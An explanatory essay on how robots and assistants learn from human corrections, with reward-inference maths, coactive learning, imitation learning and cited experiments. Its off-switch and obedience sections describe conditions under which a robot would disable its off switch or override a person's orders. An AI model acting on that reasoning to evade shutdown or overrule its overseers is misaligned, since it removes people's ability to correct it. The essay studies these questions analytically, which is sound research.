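# What a human correction tells a learning system

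## What counts as a correction, and three ways to read one

A correction is an act by which a person changes something a system has done or is doing, or asks for it to be changed. People correct robot arms by pushing them, driver-assistance systems by taking the wheel, and writing assistants by typing a complaint. When the person stops the system or takes control while it acts, the correction is also an intervention. Engineers care about corrections because almost anyone can object when a machine goes wrong, even though hardly anyone can write down in advance everything they want from it. But people rarely supply a rule with the objection, so a machine that learns from it has to infer a rule for later from a single act.

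A robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a desk, on a path that runs over an open laptop. A person at the desk pushes the arm aside by hand, and the cup goes round the laptop. The push also lifts the cup a little and makes the path longer. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, set up the laptop task in simulation and then on a real arm with seven joints. Their robot tracked only two things in that task, the laptop and the length of the path. Height above the table comes from another of their tasks, and adding it makes the push much harder to interpret. The person might want cups kept away from laptops, carried higher, or taken the long way round.

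Speech raises the same difficulty. A user asks an assistant to summarise a contract, gets four paragraphs, and replies "no, shorter". The correction could apply to this summary, all summaries, or everything the assistant writes from now on. A correction's scope is the range of later situations the person means it to cover, and neither the push nor the reply specifies it.

### Corrections and other kinds of feedback

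Corrections are one of several ways to teach a machine. The table sets them beside the others, using the cup.

| Act | What the person does | Responds to behaviour they have seen? | Offers an alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Guides the arm by hand through the whole task | Not necessarily | Yes, a complete one |
| Comparison | Watches two paths and picks one | Yes | Only by choosing |
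| Praise or blame | Says "bad", or gives the path two out of ten | Yes | No |
| Instruction | Says "keep it off my laptop" before the arm starts | No | Yes, in words |
| Correction | Pushes the arm aside on its way | Yes | Yes, usually a partial one |

Instructions and corrections differ partly in timing. The survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) separates feedback, which follows an action, from instructions, which do not. "Keep it off my laptop" is an instruction before the robot arm moves and a correction once the cup is over the keyboard. For physical contact, *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) separates demonstrations from corrections by how much of the motion the person takes over. Guiding the arm through the entire task is a demonstration, while pushing, pulling or twisting it to fix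 one part is a correction.

A correction also supports a weaker conclusion than a demonstration does. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines a correction as a change to a stretch of behaviour that makes it better than the original, and generally assumes that a demonstration shows the best behaviour by the person's own standards. So the push shows that going round the laptop is better than going over it, but not that this was the best way round. Someone who lunges at a moving arm has probably not stopped to work that out.

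Some acts don't fit neatly in the table. Hitting the stop button is an intervention, but the only alternative it provides is doing nothing. "No, shorter" includes some blame and a direction, but the user has not written the shorter text.

### Trajectories, policies, features and rewards

A trajectory is the sequence of states a system passes through during a task. For the arm, that means its positions and speeds from picking up the cup to setting it down. A policy is the rule the system uses to choose its action in each situation. An assistant's policy is, in effect, the trained model, which produces the next reply from the conversation so far.

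A feature is a measurable aspect of behaviour. Suppose the robot's planned path is 80 centimetres long, passes over the laptop for 30 centimetres, and keeps the cup 20 centimetres above the table. After the push, the path is 95 centimetres long, no longer passes over the laptop, and keeps the cup 28 centimetres above the table, so one push has changed three features. A reward function scores behaviour by how well it serves what the person wants. The simplest kind multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, and the robot plans the trajectory with the highest score. Losey and colleagues' simulated robot initially gave weight only to path length, so it went in a straight line. To change its route permanently, it had to change its weights, and their learning rule does this by comparing the path's features before and after the push.

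Many systems of this kind use Bayesian updating or an approximation to it. The system starts with a probability for each possibility and adjusts it according to how well that possibility predicts what the person did. Suppose the robot starts with a 10 per cent probability that this person minds cups over laptops. Someone who minds would push the arm with probability 0.8, and someone who doesn't would knock it anyway with probability 0.1. One push raises the robot's probability that the person minds from 10 per cent to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or about 47 per cent. A second push, if it is independent of the first, raises it to about 88 per cent.

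Nobody disputes the arithmetic. The disagreement is over the 0.8 and the 0.1, which have to come from some theory of why people push.

### The three readings

The reward reading treats a correction as evidence about what the person wants in general. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) write in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that a push should change the robot's current behaviour and "should also inform the robot about our preferences more generally". Next time, the arm plans a route round the laptop before anyone touches it, even on another desk or when carrying a bowl of soup. The assistant writes shorter answers to all questions. How widely the system generalises depends on the features available to it. A robot with a feature for "laptop" will avoid laptops but still pass over tablets, while one with a feature for "electronics" will avoid both.

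The local reading treats a correction as a fix for one error only. The arm changes its path this once, delivers the cup, and goes back to its old plan tomorrow. The assistant trims the contract summary and returns to its usual length for the next one. These responses are right if the laptop was only there for the afternoon, or if the user needed that summary to fit in a text message. Under the local reading, a push is equally likely whatever the person wants in general, so the 10 per cent in the calculation above stays at 10.

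The expectation reading treats a correction as a result of what the person believed the system would or could do. People have to step in before the damage, so they act on a forecast. An assistant's user, for example, may cut off a reply after one paragraph because they assume five more are coming. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) models interventions this way, with the person comparing what they would do with what they think the robot is about to do, without having seen its next action. Perhaps the arm was going to swing clear of the laptop a moment later, and the person could not tell. A system that reads the push this way would keep its plan next time but start the swing earlier, where people can see it. Beliefs about ability matter too, since someone who thinks the arm cannot lift any higher will push it sideways, whatever route they would have preferred.

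### What a wrong reading costs

If the reward reading is wrong, the system over-generalises. In the cup case, the arm might learn that the person likes cups held high and carry the next one at a height from which a fall would break it. Losey and colleagues simulated a similar error with a person who wanted the cup lower but also tended to pull it towards their own body. A robot that adjusted the weight of every feature the pushes changed needed correction on 5.24 time steps on average, compared with 3.56 for one that adjusted only the weight of the most-changed feature. The extra corrections were needed to undo what the person had not meant to teach. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021), a robot holds a bag of groceries between two arms. A person pushes one arm away from a hat, which brings it closer to the other arm, and a robot that interprets that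 push on its own infers that the person wants the bag squeezed.

A system can also over-generalise by copying the correction itself. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks. For each task, they trained a separate value function, which estimates how much success an action leads to, and used it to score each corrective action. The people's corrections scored below their own full demonstrations. At the same points in the task, the actions the robot eventually learned scored at least as well as the human ones. This is partly because a task can have several good solutions. A person may steer the robot towards a grasp from the left when it is already heading for a good one from the right.

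For assistants, the closest evidence concerns stored memories. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models memories of a user's personal tastes, such as liking speed or simplicity, then set them unrelated professional tasks. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, and the model may choose a "quick" check over a "comprehensive" one before merging a large product catalogue. The models shifted between 38 and 83 per cent of the critical settings towards worse values, against 5 to 12 per cent with neutral memories. The researchers refined the scenarios to produce as much drift as possible, so these worst-case figures are a poor guide to how often it happens in ordinary use. The memories were not corrections, but if an assistant stores "no, shorter" as "prefers brevity", the correction becomes the same kind of memory. The researchers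 also found that memory software often drops the context in which a taste was expressed and stores it as a general instruction.

The local reading fails in the opposite direction, by generalising too little, so the error comes back. The traditional robot controller is an extreme case. It gives way under the hand like a spring and returns to its old path when the hand lets go, having learned nothing. A robot that keeps the changed path does better, but only near the point of contact. In Losey and colleagues' laptop simulation, this kind of robot needed more pushes and more human effort than the robot that learned weights, which avoided the laptop on its own after four pushes. The simulation's design favours learning weights, because the simulated person had a fixed dislike of cups over laptops, so the result shows how much the reward reading helps when it is true.

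Language models make the same mistake with stated preferences. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tested whether models could apply a preference to new situations where the same reason held. The models did worse there than in the original kind of situation. When reminded to consider the user's preferences, several models scored higher on the new situations than they had on the original kind without a reminder. So at least some of the failure seems to happen because models overlook the preference, not because they can't apply it.

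Ignoring the person's expectations can also lead a robot to learn a preference the person doesn't have. Suppose the arm had been about to pass the laptop on the far side, and the person, not knowing this, pushed it to the near side. A robot that compares the two paths will learn that near is better than far, though the person never saw the far-side route and has no such preference. They do care about the laptop, but the robot's plan already took care of that. Such mistakes may also be systematic. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise an arm sorting coloured shapes. People tended to withhold needed corrections from a robot that performed poorly and were more likely to give unneeded ones to a robot that performed well. A robot that treats each push as a judgement of its plan would therefore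 be learning partly from people's opinion of the robot.

### One act, several readings

Each reading can be right about part of the same push. The person wants the laptop safe, and will still want that tomorrow. The lift was just a result of how the arm moved when they pushed it. They pushed when they did because they thought the arm would keep going straight. Korkmaz and Bıyık's example shows how wants and expectations combine. A robot moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. The observer steps in if the jar is glass but probably doesn't if it is plastic, although they expect the robot to do the same thing in both cases.

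It helps to separate the decision to step in from the change that follows, as *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) does. We can learn more about the person's goal from the change and more about what they would tolerate from the decision. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) tested the two parts separately on 876 corrections from 120 people. Comparing the motion after the intervention with the motion it replaced worked particularly well for inferring the person's goal, while the robot's behaviour leading up to the intervention was a strong basis for predicting corrections. The goal in this study was a spot on a workbench, which is much simpler than a preference about laptops.

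The timing of a push, later pushes and the absence of a push can all help to tell the readings apart. A push may not come at the moment of the fault. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people stepped in after progress had stalled for a while, rather than at a single bad action. The robot with the groceries gets the right answer once it considers the corrections together, because as a set they keep it clear of the hat while it holds on to the bag. Korkmaz and Bıyık take a decision not to intervene as a sign that the robot's action was good enough, but the people who let a poor robot's errors pass make that inference risky.

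The wording of a spoken correction can also show how widely it applies. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a household robot whose owner might tell it to use a different cleaner, or to always use a special one on wooden surfaces of this type. The word "always" mostly settles the scope. People often leave such words out, and listeners mostly cope. Conversation analysts study this skill as part of repair, the ways speakers deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. Software tends to rely on rules of thumb. When Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemBubble*, collected lasting preferences from real chats with assistants, they excluded conversations dominated by rewriting, polishing or summarising, reasoning that such requests usually express temporary needs. Their filter would probably discard the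 chat about the contract, including "no, shorter". They assumed the local reading and did not test it against what the users meant.

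## The mathematics of a correction as evidence about what the person wants

To use the reward reading for any push and any task, we need a way to work out numbers like the 0.8 and 0.1 in the coffee cup calculation from what a person wants. The usual approach is to model the push as a choice among the things the person could have done, and assume that people choose fairly well but not perfectly.

### Corrections as choices

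Jeon and colleagues call this model reward-rational choice, and they apply it to demonstrations, comparisons and spoken instructions as well as corrections. It starts with a set of options, C, from which the person chose. A reward function scores trajectories, and a push or a sentence isn't a trajectory, so the model also needs a map, ψ, from each option to the robot behaviour it would produce. The person is Boltzmann-rational, which means they pick better options exponentially more often, but not always. Someone with reward function r picks option c with probability

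P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The number β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. Bayes' rule then turns the choice into evidence about the reward function:

P(r | c) = P(c | r) · P(r) / Z

P(r) is the probability the robot gave to r beforehand, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

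Suppose a person at the desk can either leave the arm alone or push it round the laptop. Someone who minds cups over laptops values the detour 2 points above the straight path, while someone who doesn't mind values it 1 point below because it takes longer. With β = 1, the formula gives a push probability of 0.88 for the first person and 0.27 for the second. One push then raises the robot's probability that this person minds from 10 per cent to 27. With β = 2 it rises to 48 per cent, and with β = 5 to 94. With β = 0 it stays at 10. The more reliable the robot assumes people are, the more the same push changes its estimate.

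Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form as follows. If we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by a certain amount on average, many patterns of choice are possible. The Boltzmann pattern has the highest entropy of these, so it adds no further assumption about the person. This is a good reason to use the formula when we know nothing else, but it isn't evidence that people push robots this way. The formula makes an error less likely only to the extent that it reduces the reward, whereas someone who always pulls the arm towards their own body errs in a particular direction.

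The choice of options matters as much as β. For a physical correction, Jeon and colleagues take C to be every displacement of the arm the person could have applied at that moment. A 10-centimetre push then counts as evidence against wanting a 20-centimetre one, since the person could have pushed further. They also describe a weaker version that treats the push only as a comparison between the robot's path and the improved one.

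### From one push to new weights

Losey and colleagues needed an update fast enough to run while the person's hand was still on the arm. They score a trajectory ξ as θ · Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) lists the total of each feature along the path and θ lists the weights. Only the person knows the weights, so choosing the robot's best actions is a partially observable Markov decision process, which is far too slow to solve exactly for an arm with seven joints. They simplify the problem by having the robot plan as if it will learn the true weights at the next moment, which means it never moves just to gather information. The robot also keeps a single best estimate of the weights, rather than a probability for every possible set, and compares whole trajectories rather than single actions.

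The derivation begins with the push itself. A push acts at one moment, and if the robot moved only that point of its plan, the path would have a spike in it. Losey and colleagues spread the push along the path instead:

ξ′ = ξ + μA⁻¹u

Here ξ is the planned trajectory and u is the person's force, which is zero except at the moment of contact. μ sets how far a given force bends the path, and the matrix A ties each point to its neighbours while the two ends stay fixed. The resulting trajectory, ξ′, bulges smoothly round the laptop, and the method treats it as the one the person intended.

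Next they need the probability of that intention, given the weights. They assume the person favours trajectories with a high reward that stay close to the robot's plan, because pushing takes effort:

P(ξ′ | ξ, θ) ∝ exp(θ · Φ(ξ′) − λ‖ξ′ − ξ‖²)

The constant λ is the price of effort. To make this a proper probability, the robot would have to divide by a total over every trajectory the person might have intended, which takes too long. Losey and colleagues approximate that total with a standard technique, Laplace's method, centred on the planned path. The approximation leaves

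P(ξ′ | ξ, θ) ≈ exp(θ · Φ(ξ′) − θ · Φ(ξ) − λ‖ξ′ − ξ‖²)

and only two trajectories remain in the comparison, the planned one and the intended one.

The robot also has a starting guess, θ₀. They give it a bell-shaped prior around that guess with variance α. Taking logarithms, and dropping the effort term because it doesn't involve θ, the best estimate is the θ that maximises

θ · [Φ(ξ′) − Φ(ξ)] − ‖θ − θ₀‖² / 2α

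The first part rewards weights that put the intended path well ahead of the planned one. The second penalises weights far from the starting guess. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule:

θ₁ = θ₀ + α[Φ(ξ′) − Φ(ξ)]

The robot raises or lowers each feature's weight in proportion to how much the push raised or lowered that feature. The step size α is the variance of the starting guess, so a robot that is less sure of its weights changes them more. Each later push adds its own difference in features. The robot applies the rule at every time step while the person is touching it, so it generally learns more from a longer push.

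Suppose a robot has a step size of 0.5 and weights of zero on laptop clearance and height. This time the push that moves the cup away from the laptop also lowers the cup slightly. Clearance changes by +0.4 and height by −0.1, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Feature | Change made by the push | Weight change, all features updated | Weight change, largest feature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop clearance | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
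| Height | −0.1 | −0.05 | 0 |

The small dip can change which route the robot takes later. Suppose it has two routes of equal length. The first has a clearance of 0.50 and a height of 0.70, and the second has a clearance of 0.45 and a height of 0.30. With both weights updated, the routes score 0.065 and 0.075, so the robot takes the second and passes closer to the laptop. With only the clearance weight updated, they score 0.10 and 0.09, so it takes the first.

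The last column of the table follows Losey and colleagues' one-at-a-time rule, which they contrast with the all-at-once rule derived above. It assumes the person means to change only one feature at a time. For each feature, the robot computes how its plan would shift if that feature's weight changed, then picks the feature whose shift best matches the push. That calculation is also too slow to run during contact, so Losey and colleagues assume that changing a weight mostly changes its own feature. The robot then only has to pick the feature that changed most. The features have to be on comparable scales, because otherwise measuring height in millimetres would be enough to make its change the largest.

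The one-at-a-time rule still lets the system learn several things during a task, since the person can correct clearance now and height a second later. But the rule discards information when someone wants to change two things with one push, and the system learns the wrong thing when the accidental change is bigger than the intended one. In Losey and colleagues' own user study, the rule was clearly better only when more than one weight started out wrong.

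### The same rule in search engines

Search engine researchers had already arrived at the all-at-once rule. In coactive learning, a system presents a result, the user responds with a somewhat better one, and the system adjusts. In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012), Shivaswamy and Joachims proposed the Preference Perceptron, an algorithm that adds the features of the user's version to the weights and subtracts the features of its own. Losey and colleagues point out that this is the all-at-once rule with a step size of one. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016), Jain, Sharma and colleagues had also applied the rule to robot arms. Their users could move one point of a planned path, for example to keep a knife away from a flower, and the robot planned better the next time. By contrast, Losey and colleagues' robot changes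 its plan during the task.

The match matters because the two derivations rest on different assumptions. Losey and colleagues start from a theory of how people choose. Shivaswamy and Joachims need only assume that each correction closes at least some fraction κ of the gap between what the system offered and the best it could have offered. They then prove a limit on the system's average regret, which is how far its results fall short of the best ones by the user's own standards:

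average regret ≤ (average violation) / κ + 2R‖w‖ / (κ√T)

Here R is an upper bound on the size of the features, w is the user's true weights, and T is the number of rounds. A violation is the amount by which a correction falls short of the promised improvement. If R and ‖w‖ are both 1, each correction closes at least half the gap, and there are no violations, the limit is 0.4 after 100 rounds and 0.2 after 400. They also show that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) derives the same update and worst-case rate by treating the update as a step down the slope of an error function.

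So a robot can learn from corrections that are far from perfect, without knowing β or κ. However, the violation term shrinks only if violations become rarer or smaller. A person who keeps making the same mistake when pushing the robot can keep the limit above zero, however long the robot learns. The proof also assumes that what the person wants is a weighted sum of features the robot already has.

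Shivaswamy and Joachims checked whether ordinary behaviour supplies improvements, using recorded Google searches by 16 students. They moved the results each student had clicked to the top of the list and compared the new list with the original, using relevance rankings from five human assessors. The new list was better for about 60 per cent of queries and worse for about 10 per cent. For most of the rest, the clicks implied no change. This is encouraging for search, but a click is a much less noisy signal than a push on a moving robot arm.

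### Stopping the robot, and the choice of how to object

Switching a robot off fits the same formula with two options. If the person does nothing, the robot finishes its planned trajectory. If they press the button, it follows the plan up to that moment and then stays where it is. Jeon and colleagues therefore treat the press as a comparison between a frozen arm and the rest of the plan:

P(off | r) = exp(β · r(stopped)) / [exp(β · r(stopped)) + exp(β · r(continued))]

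If a person presses the stop button while a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee, the arm freezes in mid-air, which is of little use to them, so the rest of its plan was probably worse. The press is therefore stronger evidence against the plan when stopping has a worse outcome. But it doesn't show which part of the remaining plan was the problem, because the person is comparing stopping with everything the arm had yet to do.

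A person who presses stop has usually also decided not to push. Jeon and colleagues call this decision meta-choice and model it with the same formula, but with kinds of feedback as the options. The person tends to pick the kind that would lead to better robot behaviour on average, and a separate number, β₀, measures how reliably they do so. If someone stops the arm when they could easily have pushed it aside, this suggests that none of the available pushes would have been good enough.

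A test of the idea used a simulated grid with a goal and a patch of lava, where a simulated person could either correct the robot's path or switch it off. In one layout, every possible correction led through the lava, so switching the robot off was the best choice. A robot that took the rejected corrections into account became more certain that lava was bad. In another layout, correcting was better, and the person's choice not to switch the robot off was evidence that reaching the goal mattered. In both cases, the robot that considered the rejected options did better in new layouts than one that looked only at the feedback it received, and its advantage grew with β₀.

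The extra inference is risky if the person didn't weigh the alternatives. When the simulated person picked between kinds of feedback at random and the robot assumed a deliberate choice, its beliefs ended up far from where they should have been, and it performed worse. When the person chose with at least moderate care, it made little difference if the robot misjudged how careful they were. A real person may hit stop because the button is under their hand, or because the arm is heavy. Jeon and colleagues note that the model could include the person's effort, but they didn't test this, and these experiments had no human participants.

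### Why a robot would allow the correction

So far the robot has had no control over whether the person can correct it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a robot that wants the best for a person would leave its off switch working. The robot is considering an action with value U to the person. The person knows U, but the robot is unsure of it. The robot can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

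If the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. The robot acts when U is positive and stops when U is negative, which is what it would have chosen if it had known U. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard result in decision theory that free information never has negative value to someone who can use it.

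The picture changes when the person makes mistakes. Suppose carrying the cup across the desk is worth +1 if the route is fine and −2 if it isn't. A person of the Boltzmann kind might let a good action go ahead 73 per cent of the time and a bad one 12 per cent of the time. The robot's expected values are then:

| Robot's probability that the route is fine | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who sometimes errs |
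|---|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| 98 per cent | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.71 |

The robot that is 70 per cent sure should wait for either person. The robot that is 98 per cent sure should still wait for the perfect one, but it expects to do better by overriding the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version for a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive to wait, Δ, is

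Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(correction)

where π′ is how sharply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, E[π′] is the average of that slope, and Pr(correction) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the off switch were triggered at random, for instance by lightning. The first is what it gains because the person's decisions depend on the action's real value. A robot has reason to accept correction when it is uncertain and the person is informative. Their example of the opposite case is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone: the car knows what it should do, the toddler has little idea, and a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

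Making robots so uncertain that they always wait would make them less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty made it defer more but achieve less, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

Later work reaches similar conclusions in other versions of the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates it as a standard game of incomplete information, in which chance draws the action's value. It also covers cases where the robot can't always trust the person to be rational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot has to estimate the person's preferences from what they communicate. If the person is fully rational, the robot again has no reason to disable the switch. If the person is less rational, the robot's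 uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for it to leave the switch alone.

The off-switch game doesn't fully depend on reading a correction as evidence about what the person wants. U is the value of one action on one occasion, so the robot has reason to wait even if it learns nothing from the press that applies later. The game also has only one round, and the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if other sources were available, a robot might do better by disabling the switch, learning what it needs elsewhere, and then deciding for itself.

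### When inference beats obedience

Over many rounds, the robot can use what it learned from earlier orders to judge the latest one. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a person who gives an order at every step and a robot that may or may not follow it. The paper compares a robot that always obeys with one that estimates the person's weights from all the orders so far and does whatever scores best under that estimate. It calls the extra reward the second robot earns over the first its autonomy advantage.

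Suppose someone tells the arm to go round the laptop on nine days, then gets distracted on the tenth and tells it to go straight across. The obedient robot goes across, but the inferring robot gives the tenth order less weight than the other nine and goes round. Milli and colleagues prove that, if its model of the person is correct, the best inferring robot never does worse on average than the obedient one, and that the two behave identically only if the person never errs. With a more error-prone person, the advantage takes longer to appear because their orders are noisier evidence, but it is eventually larger because there are more mistakes to avoid.

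This result depends on the robot having the right model of the person, and Milli and colleagues also test what happens when the model is wrong. A wrong guess about how often the person errs is harmless for a simple robot that ignores any prior and uses the weights that make the observed orders most probable. The wrong guess multiplies all the estimated weights by the same factor, so the robot's ranking of actions stays the same. If the robot also uses a prior, the ranking can change, because the guess affects how far the orders can outweigh the prior.

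Missing features are more serious. Perhaps the person sent the cup straight across on the tenth day because a child was standing on the other side of the desk. If the robot has no feature for children, it treats the order as a slip and disobeys when it should have obeyed. In simulations with ten actions to choose from, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than that robot. These results favour including too many features when designers are unsure which ones matter.

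Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to detect the problem. After hearing a single order, the simple robot described above will follow it as long as some set of weights could make the ordered action the best one. So the robot obeys every order during a trial period, and checks for each one whether it would have obeyed if it had heard only that order. If it often wouldn't have, its features probably can't express what the person wants, and it should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

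The authors advise aiming for robots that can judge when to follow an order, but erring on the side of obedience for now. This seems right for the models they study, where a false belief about the person does more harm than a missed chance to improve on an order. However, the simulated people all make Boltzmann-type errors, and the authors acknowledge that real people don't.

### What the model takes for granted

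These methods can be very precise about what a push implies, but only under assumptions that a real push may not satisfy.

Under the all-at-once rule, the robot treats every difference between the planned path and the intended path as deliberate. Under the one-at-a-time rule, it treats only the largest change as deliberate. Both rules also depend on how the robot spreads the push along its path, because the person applied force at one point and the robot constructed the rest of the "intended" path.

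Inferring what a person wants from a correction assumes that the person knows their options and that the robot knows which options they had. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper one. A robot that assumes they saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging and paying more. The same problem arises when someone can reach only one side of the robot's arm, so they can push the cup away from themselves but can't pull it closer.

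Freedman and colleagues used demonstrations in small grid worlds to simulate a robot's mistakes about which options a person had. The typical mistake did no harm, because it didn't change the robot's beliefs enough to alter its behaviour. Some kinds of mistake cancelled out on average, provided the person would have made the same choice from the options the robot assumed. The damage was greatest when the robot wrongly thought the best option had been available to the person and also failed to consider some options they did have. In the extreme case, the robot concluded the opposite of what the person wanted. Freedman and colleagues did not test corrections, where the robot has to guess the options in much the same way.

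**The known features can express what the person wants.** If the robot has no feature for distance to the table, a push that brings the cup closer to the table will still change some of its other features, and the update rule will adjust their weights. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues have the robot estimate β along with the weights. If no set of weights explains the push well, the estimate of β falls and the push counts for little, as it did at β = 0 in the laptop calculation. An earlier version of the method, in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), greatly reduced unintended learning from pushes unrelated to the robot's features while still learning from the relevant ones.

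This protects the robot from some false lessons, but it doesn't supply the missing feature. It can also fail when a known feature happens to explain the push fairly well. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often as the robot's set of features grows, since a larger set can explain almost any single push. That complicates the advice to include more features than needed. A robot with more features is more likely to follow the current correction, but it may need many more corrections to detect that it has misinterpreted the reason for the push.

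**The model assumes constant weights and independent corrections.** Losey and colleagues recognise that people's objectives can change from task to task and even from day to day, but their model holds the weights constant while the robot learns. Their update also treats pushes as independent once the weights are known, although a second push may only complete the correction that the first one began. Because the weights are constant, the robot carries a lesson about laptop clearance to every later situation in which it uses them. The model cannot represent a person who wanted the cup kept clear of the laptop only that afternoon.

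## Formal models of a correction as a local fix or as a reaction to what the person expected

In some models, a robot can respond to a push by changing its path for a few seconds, or by learning what to do in one kind of situation, without inferring what the person wants in general or why they objected. Other models explain the objection by what the person thought the robot was about to do.

### Bending the path without learning

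The traditional controller that gives way like a spring is known as impedance control. A person has to keep pulling against it, because the robot's plan hasn't changed. Losey and O'Malley (2017), in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, let the push change the plan too, but only for a short time. At each moment the robot takes the next τ seconds of its plan and replaces them with

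γ′ = γ + μδHf

Here γ is the list of positions the robot had planned to pass through, γ′ is the new list, and f is the force the person is applying now. δ is the time between positions, and μ sets how far a given force moves the path. H is a fixed list of numbers that sets the shape of the change. It is zero at both ends, so the new path leaves the old one and rejoins it without a jolt. In between, it moves the path in the direction of the push while keeping the motion smooth, as human reaching movements are. The robot assumes the person will keep pushing exactly as they are now for the next τ seconds.

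After τ seconds the robot is back on its original path. The reward-learning rule in the previous section starts with a similar bend and then adjusts the robot's weights, which Losey and O'Malley's robot does not do.

Ten people tested the method by using a wrist-operated device to steer a cursor round a circle with two obstacles in the way. With impedance control alone, they applied an average torque of 4.64 newton-metres and pushed 58 per cent of the time. When the planned path could also change shape, these figures fell to 2.25 newton-metres and 21 per cent. Collisions and tracking errors rose slightly. Neither increase was statistically significant, but ten people are too few to rule out a small loss of accuracy.

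Each person completed 65 laps with each controller, and on every lap the robot headed for the same two obstacles. The method assumes only that the push points in a useful direction at that moment. In this experiment each push changed the path for 1.25 seconds, so if an arm took three seconds to pass a laptop, one tap would not get a cup around it. The effect of an accidental knock also ends just as quickly. Losey and O'Malley left the comparison with learning to future work. They expected that learning might need fewer pushes and that bending the path might be more intuitive and faster to compute.

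### Copying the person's actions

A robot can also keep the fix but apply it only in situations like the one where the person made it. Imitation learning works this way, with the robot learning a policy by copying an expert. The simplest version trains on recordings of the expert doing the task. But a mistake can put the robot in a situation the expert never encountered, where the recordings don't help and the robot makes more mistakes. If the robot errs with probability ε in the expert's situations, its extra loss compared with the expert over a task of T steps can grow as fast as T²ε.

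Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, address this with the DAgger (dataset aggregation) algorithm. The robot attempts the task, and the expert gives the action they would have taken in every state the robot visited. The robot adds these labels to the earlier ones, retrains, and tries again. The extra loss then grows roughly as uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the states the robot itself visits, and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 1, T²ε is 10 and uTε is 0.1. If the expert can't undo the mistake, such as spilling coffee into a keyboard, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

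DAgger asks people to give labels while they are not fully in control, which Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, consider a serious problem. People steer partly by feeling how the machine responds. If their commands have no effect, or take effect only some of the time, the machine seems to lag and they may overcorrect. In the human-gated version, the person decides when to take over and keeps sole control until they hand it back:

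π(x) = g(x) · π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) · π_N(o)

Here π is the policy that drives the combined system, π_H is the person's policy and π_N is the robot's. The gate g(x) is 1 if the person considers the state x unsafe and 0 otherwise. The robot records the person's actions only while the gate is 1, and each recorded action becomes a label for one state.

The person responds to the full state x, but the robot observes only o, the part its sensors pick up. Suppose someone steers the cup the long way round because a child is standing by the desk, and the robot can't detect children. The robot will learn to take the long way whenever the desk looks the same.

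Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a two-lane road with parked cars to weave between. All the policies started from 10,000 labels and then trained for five more rounds, with about 2,000 new labels in each. In simulation, the human-gated version learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, as measured by collisions and departures from the road. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the robot had control more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that perceived lag made the drivers' labels worse.

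Their method assumes that people act well during a takeover and notice danger quickly enough to begin one. Even if both are true, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) point out in *Expert Intervention Learning* that a robot trained only on takeovers learns how to recover but has no direct incentive to avoid danger. For example, an arm could learn to pull the cup back from over the laptop perfectly and still keep carrying it there.

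### Learning from the fact of a takeover

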